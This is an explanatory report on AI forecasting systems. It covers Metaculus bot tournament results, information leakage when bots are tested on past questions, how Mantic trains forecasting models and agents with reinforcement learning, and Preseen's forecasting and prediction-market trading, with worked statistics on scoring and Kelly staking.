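In early 2025 the model mattered far more than the code around it. Metaculus reports that a template bot running OpenAI's o1 won the first-quarter bot tournament, when most competitors were using cheaper models. The best template bot came 2nd of 96 in the next quarter, 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. By the fall, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a frontier model, one of the most capable available, so a good model no longer set a bot apart.

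The nine-month estimate that Alexander used in July comes from that fall season. The five best bots with more elaborate scaffolds beat the template bot running GPT-5 by 5 to 11 peer points per question. Models improve by 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals about six to twelve months of progress, and nine is the middle of the range.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Metaculus picked the five best bots after the results were in, so some of their lead was probably luck. Some of the lead may also have come from using several models instead of one. The estimate could be too low because the template bot already searches the news and combines five runs, so the comparison leaves out whatever those steps add to a model on its own.

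The choice of model makes a large difference even when the rest of the system stays the same. FutureSearch ran eight models through its forecasting agent on 2,386 past questions between June and August 2026. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 5, the best, to 0.149 for two Chinese models. Combining several agent runs improved on the best score by only about 0.005. Part of the difference between models may come from some having more recent training data.

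More computing time also helps. Metaculus ran eight pairs of template bots, and the bots in each pair differed only in how much reasoning the model did. The bot that did more reasoning won in all eight pairs. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries, but they all answered the same questions.

The choice of search provider seems to matter much less. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the same model, DeepSeek-R1, eleven different research setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question and AskNews 3.23, which is no real difference, and other providers had led in earlier seasons. But the test was too small to separate AskNews clearly even from a bot that did no research, so one provider could still have a useful advantage, though not a huge one.

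### What bot makers' surveys can show

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each season and compares their methods with their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a habit and a high score always went together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The fall 2025 survey seemed to offer several lessons, but most of them faded in the spring:

| Habit | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
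|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The two surveys measured scores somewhat differently, which may explain part of the change. Chance probably explains much of the rest. Metaculus tested 33 habits in the spring, enough that one or two should pass the usual significance test even if none has any effect. Four passed, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest was using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, at +0.42.

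Even a reliable correlation would not show that a habit caused the higher scores. Makers with more money can afford better models, more runs and more testing, so any of these may appear to work because of the others. The analysis covered the makers of only 48 of the 180 bots, and prize winners were overrepresented because they had to answer to collect their money. Combining several forecasts had a slightly negative correlation with scores in the spring (−0.19), despite the mathematical argument and the direct experiments in its favour. The experiments deserve more weight than this correlation because they compare the same bot with and without combining forecasts.

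Adding steps without such tests can make a bot worse, as one maker's experience suggests. The maker's bot came 20th in the fall with a simple design. For the spring, the maker added extremizing, blending with the crowd's forecast, wider searches and a rule against forecasting on thin research, and the bot dropped to about 63rd.

### Testing on past questions

Bot makers don't want to wait months to find out whether a change helped, so many test their bots on questions that have already resolved. The bot is supposed to use only information available on the day of the original forecast, but later information gets in through both the search results and the model's training data.

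El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the first problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages dated before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The rates were higher for DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55%.

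The date filter fails because it relies on a page's date, and the page's contents can change after that date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar linking to news of a December 2023 launch. Some pages showed the wrong date for their last update. Even missing information could reveal an answer, as when a timeline of US–Iranian conflict running to 2025 mentioned no war.

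El Lahib and colleagues then gave an OpenAI model either clean or leaky pages for 93 questions that had at least one page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with strongly leaky ones. They chose questions with known leaks, so the result shows how badly leaks can distort a test but not how much they distort the average one. Still, the effect is several times larger than any gain from recalibration.

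To keep out later information, Murphy used a date filter, a second model to check each page, date limits on data tools, and a block on the pages that would settle the question. Another model audited the results that got through and still found later information in 1.5% of them. Because the agent ran many searches, these leaks appeared in the results for 14 of the 76 questions on which it had searched the web. The filter also removed about 30% of the clean results, so the agent had less information than it would have had if it had been forecasting at the time.

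FutureSearch instead keeps a frozen copy of the web and lets its agents read only the stored pages. But its system still uses a live search engine to find and rank those pages, so current relevance rankings can affect which ones the agents see.

The second problem is harder because telling a model to ignore what it has learned works poorly. Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *TEMPO* that deleting the knowledge wouldn't work either, because a fact from March is legitimate evidence for a forecast dated April but a leak for one dated February. They instead train the model to select its evidence by date, and reward accuracy only once it has stopped using facts from after the forecast date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) estimates how much each leaked fact influenced a forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to measure leakage by comparing a model's errors on questions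 that resolved before and after the end date of its training data. But a model also knows more about the period just before that date, so some of its advantage on the earlier questions is legitimate.

The simplest precaution is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training data end, but published cutoff dates aren't fully reliable. When FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5 on questions dated close to the model's cutoff, it also asked about hard-to-guess events of May 2026, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. The model got none of the five right, and its lead over other models was no larger on the questions where leakage was most likely.

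FutureSearch says in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it did most of its development on past questions but treats live tournaments as the real test. Its published standings for the summer Cup show laertes in first place with 1,098.5 points. FutureSearch's own bot, with 1,021.5, is just above the third-best human, which matches the AI system in fifth place. Since laertes and Mantic's bot were the two that beat every human, Mantic's came second.

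## Mantic's forecasting system

Mantic's 2025 bots used commercially available language models. The company has since begun training its own, first to make predictions from research that other models had done, and later to do the research as well.

### The company

Toby Shevlane and Ben Day founded Mantic in London in 2024. According to a biography on Founder Lodge, a startup database, Shevlane spent two and a half years as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on the evaluation, safety and governance of language models. Before that, Shevlane wrote an Oxford doctorate on how developers decided whether to release GPT-2 and GPT-3. Shevlane got the idea for the company at DeepMind, according to Eclibra, while needing to estimate the chances of world events that could affect AI development. Day had been head of research at Foresight Data Machines, which develops AI for steel production.

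Mantic calls its field "judgmental forecasting", which means answering questions that have too little data for a statistical trend and so require research and reasoning. When the company launched, UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025) reported that Mantic hoped to forecast anything from supply chain disruptions to geopolitical shocks for businesses and governments. One sample question was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. According to Prediction Desk's *An AI just beat 99% of human traders*, Mantic works with traders in conventional financial markets and doesn't trade directly on the prediction market Polymarket. These traders want forecasts of the events that move prices, such as how different Japanese leaders might affect bond yields.

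Mantic announced a $4 million funding round in August 2025, led by Episode 1, a London venture capital firm. DRW, an American trading firm, also took part, and Mantic lists researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its individual investors. Eclibra reports a $25 million round on 18 September 2026, led by Radical Ventures, with money from Microsoft's venture fund M12, Balderton Capital, DRW and Thinking Machines Lab. A round that size is plausible so soon after the Cup, but it needs confirmation from Mantic or a major news organisation because Eclibra's reporting on the Cup in the same article was careless.

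Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sells Tinker, a service for training language models, and hosts the two posts in which Mantic explains its training. It already had a commercial reason to publish good results from Tinker. If the report of its investment in Mantic is right, its stake in Mantic's success gives it another.

### The 2025 system

Mantic's 2025 system divided a forecasting problem into parts and gave them to models from several companies. The first of the two posts, Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, describes two phases. In the first phase, research agents collect the information a forecaster needs. For a question about whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, they look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and information on the Venezuelan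 economy. The system then condenses their findings into a prompt for a second model, which makes the prediction.

On questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, the predicting model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight, and estimates how soon the event would happen in each. Together these form a mixture model, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by any given date. The system's forecast is the probability for the deadline.

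An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose the model gives a 30% weight to a scenario in which an attack is imminent and would come after 20 days on average. It gives the other 70% to a scenario in which tension drags on and an attack would take 1,000 days on average. If the daily risk within each scenario is constant, the chance of an attack within 60 days is

0.3 × (1 − e^(−60/20)) + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−60/1000)) = 0.33

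For a 30-day deadline, the same curve gives 25%. A model that answered the two questions separately might give inconsistent figures, such as a higher chance for the shorter period. If 30 days pass without an attack, the imminent scenario becomes much less likely, and the curve gives only about a 10% chance of an attack in the remaining 30 days.

Prediction Desk gives two examples of how Mantic gained on the crowd in 2025. In the Dutch election, Mantic's bot didn't pick the winner but was less overconfident than other forecasters. In the race to lead Japan, markets strongly favoured one candidate, but Mantic had given more weight to Sanae Takaichi, who won. Two favourable examples are weak evidence of a forecaster's calibration, but they fit the scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for doubting a favourite that the crowd has overrated.

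### Training a model to predict

Mantic next replaced the rented predicting model with one it had trained for the job. It started with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, and trained it using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make answers like the best-rewarded ones more likely.

The training set had about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", covering August 2024 to December 2025. All the questions dated from after the model's original training data ended, so the model didn't know the outcomes Mantic already had. Mantic ran the research phase once for each question and stored the results. The model then answered each question eight times, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Eight answers were enough because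 even a small difference in probability changes the reward, so answers rarely tied.

Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the log score. According to Mantic, a single confident mistake can produce an enormous log penalty and push the model too far in one direction, while a Brier score always lies between 0 and 1.

Mantic then tested the model on yes/no questions from the second-quarter 2025 bot tournament. Training raised its average score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's baseline scale, where a constant 50% forecast scores 0. That is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The model scored below all the off-the-shelf models before training and finished marginally above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro.

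Research mattered even more than training. When Mantic trained the same model without the stored research and the tools for building mixture models, its score rose by only 3 points and never reached the fully equipped model's starting score. The trained model made different mistakes from the frontier models, which is why it filled two of the five places in Aitchison and colleagues' best ensemble. In the best three-model combinations, it received about half the weight.

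The comparison probably makes the trained model look somewhat better than it is. Its training questions ran to December 2025, well past the tournament used for the test. The test questions weren't among them, but some training questions could have concerned the same events, which would have given it help the other models lacked. Mantic also chose this tournament over a more recent one, on the grounds that the later questions did less to separate strong forecasters from weak ones. That is a reasonable way to choose a test, but the result doesn't show how the model would have done on the newer questions.

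### Training an agent to do the research too

The March model predicted from notes that other models had prepared, so it couldn't learn to search better. In the November post, Thinking Machines and Mantic describe an agent that does both jobs. It is a trained version of Inkling 2 Small, one of Thinking Machines' own models. Each attempt at a training question goes like this:

1. The agent receives a question and the date from which it must forecast.
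2. It searches news, Wikipedia and economic data, but its tools return only what was available on that date.
3. It can write and run code, for instance to work out how much a figure usually changes in a month.
4. It submits a probability distribution, which says how likely each possible value is.
5. The training program scores the distribution against what happened and adjusts the model.

Because the reward comes at the end, it applies to the whole attempt. A search that leads to a better forecast becomes more likely next time, even though nobody has labelled it a good search.

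### Where the questions come from

This kind of training needs many questions with known answers, and public sites have fewer useful ones than their size suggests. Mantic counted the numerical questions that Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi (another prediction market) had resolved in 2026, then removed those it couldn't use:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All resolved numerical questions | about 848,000 |
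| After removing duplicates | about 304,000 |
| After removing sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices | about 6,600 |
| After removing low-quality questions, such as next-day prices and video views | about 3,900 |

Fewer than one in 200 questions remained, so Mantic had language models write questions from news stories and built a pool of 45,000. In such systems, one model typically finds a possible question in an article, another specifies exactly how it will be resolved, and others check it for ambiguity and remove duplicates.

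Most of Mantic's questions ask for a number. One asked how many vessels would remain in the Persian Gulf according to the latest report from Japan's Foreign Ministry as of 30 June 2026. Such questions give the model more to learn from than yes/no questions, where bad reasoning can easily produce the right answer. A model that guesses between 40 and 50 vessels shows much more knowledge than one that guesses between 10 and 500, and it scores higher if both ranges contain the answer.

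An agent trained on questions written by a language model might learn the question writer's habits instead of learning to forecast. To check for this, Mantic tracked the agent's scores on public questions kept out of training. These scores rose during training along with those on Mantic's own held-out questions, which is good evidence that the skill carried over to the public questions.

The vessel question resolved in June, but Inkling 2 Small's knowledge runs to 15 September 2026, so training on questions like this one may sometimes reward the model for remembering outcomes instead of predicting them. Mantic's final test uses only forecasts made after 15 September, so a model that had only learned to remember would do badly on it.

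### Searching the past

Training involves thousands of attempts at once, each with its own date and searches. Mantic calculated that the run would have taken around nine years if the agent had used outside data services within their usage limits. The company instead continuously copies data into its own databases and records when each item appeared.

Mantic's copy of Wikipedia holds the full revision history, 1.32 terabytes of text, and the agent can search by meaning through Wikipedia as it stood on any past date. Wikipedia's public service can search only the current version and supplies old versions one page at a time. Using the revision history avoids the main flaw El Lahib and colleagues found in date-filtered web searches, which is that a page with an old date can contain newer text.

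FutureSearch builds its frozen copy of the web by saving 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses for each question when it makes the forecast. That gives its agents a wider range of sources on the questions it has prepared. Mantic's databases can be used for any question about any date they cover, which suits a company that needs tens of thousands of questions.

Tinker can also update a model without waiting for every attempt in a batch to finish, which Mantic says made its experiments run three times as fast.

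### The reward

The November agent's reward uses the log score, which favours honesty in a distribution over many values just as it does on a yes/no question. Suppose the number of vessels has a 20% chance of being low, a 50% chance of being in the middle and a 30% chance of being high. One forecast states exactly those chances, and an overconfident one puts 90% on the middle range and 5% on each of the others:

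| Outcome | True chance | Honest forecast's score | Overconfident forecast's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | −1.61 | −3.00 |
| Middle | 50% | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| High | 30% | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| Average, weighted by true chance | | −1.03 | −1.55 |

The honest forecast scores 0.52 higher on average, so a model trained on this reward should learn, over enough questions, to state honest probabilities. But the overconfident forecast scores higher half the time, and each time it does, the training pushes the model towards overconfidence. In a simulation by Mantic, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much higher on average.

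*We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats this noise as a solved problem. Language models face similar noise in basic training, when they learn to predict the next word of a text. A model may make an excellent guess and still lose points because the writer made a typo. Developers make each adjustment smaller as training goes on, so that these errors average out. The argument is sound in principle, but Mantic has far fewer questions than basic training has words, so it has much less to average over.

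Mantic reduces the noise directly. It runs several frontier models on the same question with the same tools and combines their answers into a reference forecast. The agent's reward then has two parts. The first is its log score on what happened, and the second is the average log score it would get if the reference forecast were exactly right. With λ as the weight on the real outcome, this gives

reward = λ × ln p(outcome) + (1 − λ) × Σ r ln p

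where p is the agent's probability for each possible outcome, r is the reference forecast's, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. In the vessel example, suppose the reference forecast happens to be correct and the two parts count equally. When the middle outcome occurs, the overconfident forecast's lead shrinks from 0.59 to 0.03, so that lucky result hardly teaches the agent anything wrong.

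The cost is some bias. On average, this reward is highest when the agent's forecast is a weighted blend of the truth and the reference:

best p = λ × true chance + (1 − λ) × r

If an event has a 70% chance, the frontier models forecast 60% and the two parts count equally, the agent does best by forecasting 65%. It therefore learns partly to imitate other models, including their shared mistakes. This may still be worthwhile, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a typical member, and a small model that could match the ensemble would be much cheaper to run. But imitation could also reduce the originality that made the March model so useful alongside the others.

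### How well it did

Mantic tested the finished agent on 200 numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and its own platform. The agent was about as accurate, by average log score, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons. Each of the agent's forecasts cost about one-fifteenth as much.

The price difference is large enough that small errors in the comparison hardly matter. The accuracy result is less precise. If the gap between two forecasters' scores typically varied by about 1 from question to question, a 200-question test would estimate the average gap only to within about 0.14 either way, which is the difference between giving the true outcome 40% and giving it 46%. The margin would be wider if some questions were related. The test therefore supports Mantic's phrase "roughly as accurate", but it couldn't show which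 of the two was slightly better. It also doesn't compare the agent with Fable 5.2 at high effort or with human forecasters.

Some of the test questions came from Mantic's own platform and may resemble the ones in training, which could favour its agent. The public questions limit this problem. All the forecasts were also short-range, because Mantic made them after 15 September and published the results on 24 November, at most ten weeks later.

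### Which version entered the Cup

The November agent can't be the bot that came second in the summer, because Inkling 2 Small's knowledge extends to ten days after the Cup ended. Mantic's 2025 entries used only off-the-shelf models with no special training. The summer 2026 entry was probably somewhere between those entries and the November agent. Eclibra describes a system that splits up each question, has several research agents work in parallel and combines their findings, using some models that Mantic has trained for forecasting. It also says that Mantic builds on other companies' models and has mentioned GPT-6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its blog.

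That account dates from October, and the exact mix of models Mantic used in the Cup is unknown. The Cup result is therefore evidence about Mantic's research methods and its skill in combining models, but it doesn't show how well the cheaper November agent would do against people.

### 100,000 forecasts about the S&P 500

Mantic built the cheaper agent because it wants to make many more forecasts. It estimates that the major prediction markets cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues, a tiny fraction of the forecasts that people could use. The FutureSearch forecast that Scott Alexander tried in July cost $8, and at that price 100,000 forecasts would cost $800,000.

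As a demonstration, Mantic had the agent forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The agent did this for 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't, which makes 100,000 forecasts in total. An investor could use them to see which companies the agent expects a given event to hurt most.

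These are conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will follow if something else happens. None of them is evidence of accuracy yet, because the companies haven't reported their 2027 results. At least half can never be checked, because each scenario will either happen or not, and nobody will see what a company would have earned in the other case. The rest will be checked against only 1,000 real figures, two for each company, so one wrong assumption about the American economy could make thousands of forecasts wrong at once.

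An investor would most want to know the difference between the two forecasts for a company, and that difference is even harder to test. An agent could predict a company's revenue well while being wrong about how much a war or a tariff would change it. Success on ordinary questions over a few weeks doesn't show whether an agent can estimate that effect. Alexander puts conditional forecasting first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

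## Preseen's forecasting system and its trading on live markets

Preseen, the San Francisco company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, also sells forecasts to investors. Before starting the company, one of its two founders reportedly made about $1.9 million betting on Kalshi with the help of an AI forecaster.

### The founders

Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's chief executive, was a doctoral student at Princeton working on large language models before joining the startup programme Y Combinator in summer 2025. Y Combinator's *Rid* describes the company Veselovsky took there, which was founded with Benedikt Stroebl and let people sell their belongings by text message. Rid found the buyers, negotiated with them and arranged delivery. A later entry, Y Combinator's *Chestnut Forty*, lists Veselovsky as the only founder of "The AI forecasting company for global macro events." A directory listing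 titled *Preseen* gives the same founder, batch and slogan, so Preseen is almost certainly Chestnut Forty under a new name. By the summer of 2026, The New York Times had interviewed Veselovsky about AI forecasting on its podcast Hard Fork.

The other founder is Theo Summer. Agarwal (2026) wrote about Summer in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* for South Park Commons, which led Preseen's first funding round. By that account, Summer built a forecasting tool on GPT-4 in 2022 but abandoned it because it made too many mathematical errors. The year is probably wrong, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023. In 2025 Summer rebuilt the tool with newer models, won Metaculus's fall bot tournament and quit a software job. Agarwal says 164 bots competed, but Metaculus counted 134.

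### What Preseen sells and how it says it works

A customer gives Preseen a question with a deadline, and about fifteen minutes later its agents return a probability, which they keep updating. According to NeuronFeed's *What Preseen does*, a short summary of the company's own claims, the updates run on schedules from daily to monthly, and the system also forecasts numbers and full distributions. In July 2026 the product was in early access. Agarwal mentions trials at some of the largest hedge funds, an alternative asset manager, and a financial data and media company, but doesn't name the firms.

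In Agarwal's account of the method, Veselovsky spent months building programs that collect government statistics, satellite images, procurement records and less usual signals, such as diplomats' flights and enrolment at international schools. Several agents then use these primary records to work on a question separately, so that their errors are less alike. The system reconciles their estimates. Once questions resolve, Preseen uses them to improve later forecasts.

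Agarwal calls this data and feedback the company's main advantage over anyone with a general-purpose model. Summer's win in the fall tournament is some evidence against that, because Summer was still employed elsewhere and used an idea that had failed on an earlier model. Better language models therefore probably explain much of the improvement. Tournaments also provide little feedback. A season of the bot tournament resolves about 300 questions, which is enough for a rough check of calibration but far fewer than the pool of 45,000 that Mantic used to train its agent.

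Agarwal credits the data with one success. In December 2025 the system flagged unusual Russian flight activity before any public report of it. This success is hard to assess because Agarwal doesn't say what the flights meant or whether they changed a forecast. A program that monitors thousands of data series will often find something unusual, so a fair test would also count its false alarms.

Preseen's forecasts are easier to check than its method. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, lists Preseen's probabilities and reasoning on American political questions next to those of Mantic, FutureSearch, Metaculus users and, for six events, academic experts. Anyone can use the table to score the companies as the questions resolve. But Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June and Preseen made its yes/no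 forecasts on 8 July, so Preseen had three more weeks of news.

### Ethiopian election results and the Pope's travel

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says that for one Cup question its agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs issued by the National Election Board of Ethiopia, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel schedule.

A person could do either job. Someone who doesn't read Amharic could find the right files and run them through a translator, and anyone can subscribe to a newsletter. But few people would do this for one question out of fifty, and fewer would keep checking until the question closed. The Cup's scoring, which favours early forecasts, rewards the effort.

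De Neufville doesn't say what the agent forecast on either question or whether it did better than other entrants, so the examples show what the agent can find but not how well it forecasts. De Neufville argues more generally that people often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long. An agent that can look up historical base rates for almost every part of a question needs judgment less, even if its judgment is worse than a person's.

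The same post lists the faults of forecasting agents in general. They sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss a connection that other forecasters would make. They also fail to read some web pages, especially ones that use JavaScript to load their contents. This is a problem for a system that relies on official sources, though de Neufville expects it to be fairly easy to fix.

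### Atlas and Chestnut

Preseen entered two bots, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament. The second name presumably comes from Chestnut Forty. Metaculus published these results:

| | Preseen-Atlas | Preseen-Chestnut |
|---|---|---|
| Place among 173 bots | 2nd | 5th |
| Total peer score | 5,293 | 4,162 |
| Average per question | 18.25 | 18.26 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 13.5 to 23.0 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
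| Questions answered (total divided by average) | 290 | 228 |

The two bots did equally well per question, and Chestnut finished lower because it answered 62 fewer questions. GreeneiBot2, the winner, averaged 18.90 and finished only 149 points ahead of Atlas, so these scores can't show whether GreeneiBot2 or Atlas is the better forecaster.

Luck is a poor explanation for both bots reaching the top five of 173. The case against luck would be stronger if the bots worked independently, but they may well share data and models, and both probably relied on OpenAI's models. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten highest-placed bot makers who responded had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

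Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. In a combined ranking of individuals, Atlas came 11th, ahead of one professional, and Chestnut came 15th. Chestnut's average score of 23.2 would have put it among the best professionals, but it answered only 71 of the 99, and the confidence interval runs from 11 to 35. Chestnut was the entry that did poorly in the summer Cup.

### How a probability becomes a trade

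A tournament score compares a bot with other forecasters. To make money, a bot has to be more accurate than the market price by enough to cover its costs.

A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Suppose a bot correctly estimates the chance at 70%. Each contract is then worth 70 cents on average. With a hypothetical fee of 2 cents, the bot pays 62 cents per contract and makes an average profit of 8 cents.

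The bot can't be sure that 70% is right, so it should buy only when

forecast − price > fee + allowance for error

With an allowance of 5 points, the gap has to exceed 7 points. Here it is 10, so the bot buys. If its forecast were far enough below the price, it would buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

The allowance needs to be larger than the bot's typical error, because a bot that scans hundreds of markets for the biggest disagreements with its forecasts will find questions it has misread as well as prices that are wrong. Good bots also disagree with one another. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that when Scott Alexander asked for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. If a contract on the treaty cost 1.5 cents and carried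 no fee, Preseen's system would buy it and FutureSearch's would bet against it. A trader can learn how far to trust a bot's forecasts only from a long record. It would take about 130 resolved forecasts at 70% to tell whether those events really happen 70% of the time, rather than the 62% needed to break even.

The next decision is how much to bet. A common method is the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. If p is the probability of winning and c is the cost of a $1 contract including the fee, then

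share of money to stake = (p − c) / (1 − c)

In the example this is 0.08/0.38, or 21%. A trader with $1,000 would spend about $210 on 339 contracts. Many traders stake half the Kelly amount, because the full amount is dangerous if the forecast is too confident:

| True chance | Average profit per contract | Typical growth per bet, staking 21% | Typical growth per bet, staking 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
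| 70% | 8 cents | +1.4% | +1.0% |
| 65% | 3 cents | −0.4% | +0.2% |
| 60% | −2 cents | −2.2% | −0.7% |

In the middle row, where the true chance is 65%, every contract is still a good purchase, but a trader who repeatedly stakes 21% will probably lose money over time because losses of that size take too long to win back. A trader who stakes half as much gives up less than a third of the growth when the forecast is right, and still makes a little money when the forecast is 5 points too high.

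This rule is closely related to the Cup's scoring. A trader who stakes the full Kelly amount multiplies their money by p/c if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is the trader's log score minus the market's, if the fee counts as part of the price. Growth is therefore like a peer score measured only against the market. A bot can score much better than people on Metaculus and still make no money on Kalshi if the prices there are as good as its forecasts. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, discusses why forecasting skill doesn't automatically produce trading profit in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

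### From $35 to $2 million

At a prediction market conference in June 2026, Alexander met a founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal puts the total at roughly $1.9 million and says the trading took place before Preseen was a company, so the profit is not evidence about Preseen's present system. Agarwal also credits Summer with the trading, whereas Alexander credits the AI.

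Neither publishes the trading record, and both versions probably go back to Summer. Agarwal is also an investor in the company. NeuronFeed's summary adds that Preseen reports a high all-time ranking on Kalshi, which could support the story but is also the company's own claim. Agarwal writes that other people keep Preseen's scores, which is true of its Metaculus results but doesn't apply in the same way to its Kalshi profit.

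Turning $35 into $1.9 million is more plausible than it sounds. It is a 54,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every two weeks. At the 1.4% growth per bet in the example, it would take about 780 bets in a row, or three to four a day. A program could sustain that pace, though a person would struggle to, and it would need fewer bets if some prices were badly wrong.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 54,000-fold gain. In a market with fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 54,000 chance of multiplying money that much. Selection makes luck more plausible, because Kalshi has many customers and those who lose $35 are unlikely to tell a journalist about it. The calculation also assumes that Summer never added more money.

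Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again over the next seven months, which would have produced $200 billion by Alexander's generous rounding. The founder said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money, the AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs had begun competing for what was left.

Sellers offer only a limited number of contracts at each price. A trader with $1,000 who stakes 10.5% needs about 170 contracts at 60 cents. A trader with $2 million who stakes the same share needs about 340,000, and buying that many would push the price up. Once the price reaches 68 cents, the 2-cent fee removes any profit on a contract worth 70 cents.

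Alexander estimates that a person who finds a mispriced market can put in a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. If the limit were $5,000, the example's average return of 13% would earn at most $645 per market, however rich the trader was. That would be a large gain for someone who started with $35, but someone with $2 million would need about 3,100 such markets to double their money. An AI has an advantage because it can search hundreds of markets a week for mispricings, while a person may need several hours to find and analyse one.

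### First place in Market Pulse

Preseen's best public result in finance is winning Market Pulse in the second quarter of 2026. Its bot finished ahead of every human entrant, including MarcosO, who was in the top ten of both the spring Cup and the summer Cup's July standings. Agarwal says the margin was wide. Unlike the Kalshi profit, the win came on questions that Metaculus set and scored.

One typical question is how high the VIX, a measure of expected swings in American share prices, will go. Such questions suit a program because it can use past data on how much each figure usually moves to produce a well-shaped probability curve, which gives it an advantage over entrants who draw theirs by eye. Alexander suggests that AI may have a special advantage in finance for this sort of reason, but calls the idea speculative.

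But winning the contest doesn't require beating the market. The prices of options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, imply a probability for each range of future share prices. A bot that copied those probabilities could outscore people who ignored them, but it couldn't make money from them because every other trader can see the same prices.

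## How much one Cup win proves

Laertes beat every person who entered the summer Cup, but the best forecaster doesn't always win a contest of about fifty questions. The win is stronger evidence of skill if the lead was large, the other entrants were strong, and the same bots do well in other seasons.

### How large the lead was

Laertes finished with 1,098.5 points, and FutureSearch's bot finished fifth with 1,021.5. The best human placed between them, so laertes beat the best human by at most 77 points. On 20 August, laertes led benshindel, then the best human, by 40 points, or 0.8 points per question over fifty questions.

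Whether such a lead means anything depends on how much the gap between two forecasters varies from one question to the next. The spring 2026 bot tournament offers an estimate. Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pro Forecasters on 99 questions and found an average gap of −1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The variation follows from the width of that interval:

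1. Half the width is 3.62 points.
2. Dividing by 1.98, the standard multiplier for that many questions, gives a standard error of about 1.8. This is the typical error in the average.
3. Multiplying by √99 gives about 18 points, the typical variation on a single question.
4. Multiplying by √50 gives about 128 points, the typical variation in the total gap over fifty questions.

The August lead was less than a third of the typical variation, and even 77 points is only 60% of it. On these figures, two equally good forecasters would finish at least 77 points apart in more than half of all Cups. If the season had about 60 questions, as Eclibra reports, the typical variation would be slightly larger, about 141 points.

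Gaps of this size can open and close easily, as the end of the season shows. On 20 August, Mantic's bot was 128 points behind the leader, laertes, and FutureSearch's bot, which was outside the top five, was at least as far back. Both finished within about 77 points of laertes, so each made up at least 50 points in sixteen days, more than laertes' lead over benshindel in August.

### What the calculation assumes

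The 18-point estimate comes from the bot tournament, which used a different score from the Cup's. The two scores are similar enough for a rough calculation, because in a field of hundreds the gap between two entrants' peer scores is almost exactly the gap between their log scores, which is what the team comparison measured. But the bot tournament scored each forecast at one moment, while the Cup averages scores over the life of the question.

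A bigger problem is that the spring figures compare teams, not individuals. The median of ten forecasts is less often far off than one forecaster's answer, so the gap between two individuals probably varies by more than 18 points. Even for teams, 18 may be too low. In the summer 2026 comparison, Wilson reports an average gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2. If that comparison used about as many questions as the spring one, the typical variation was about 32 points per question, or 226 over fifty questions.

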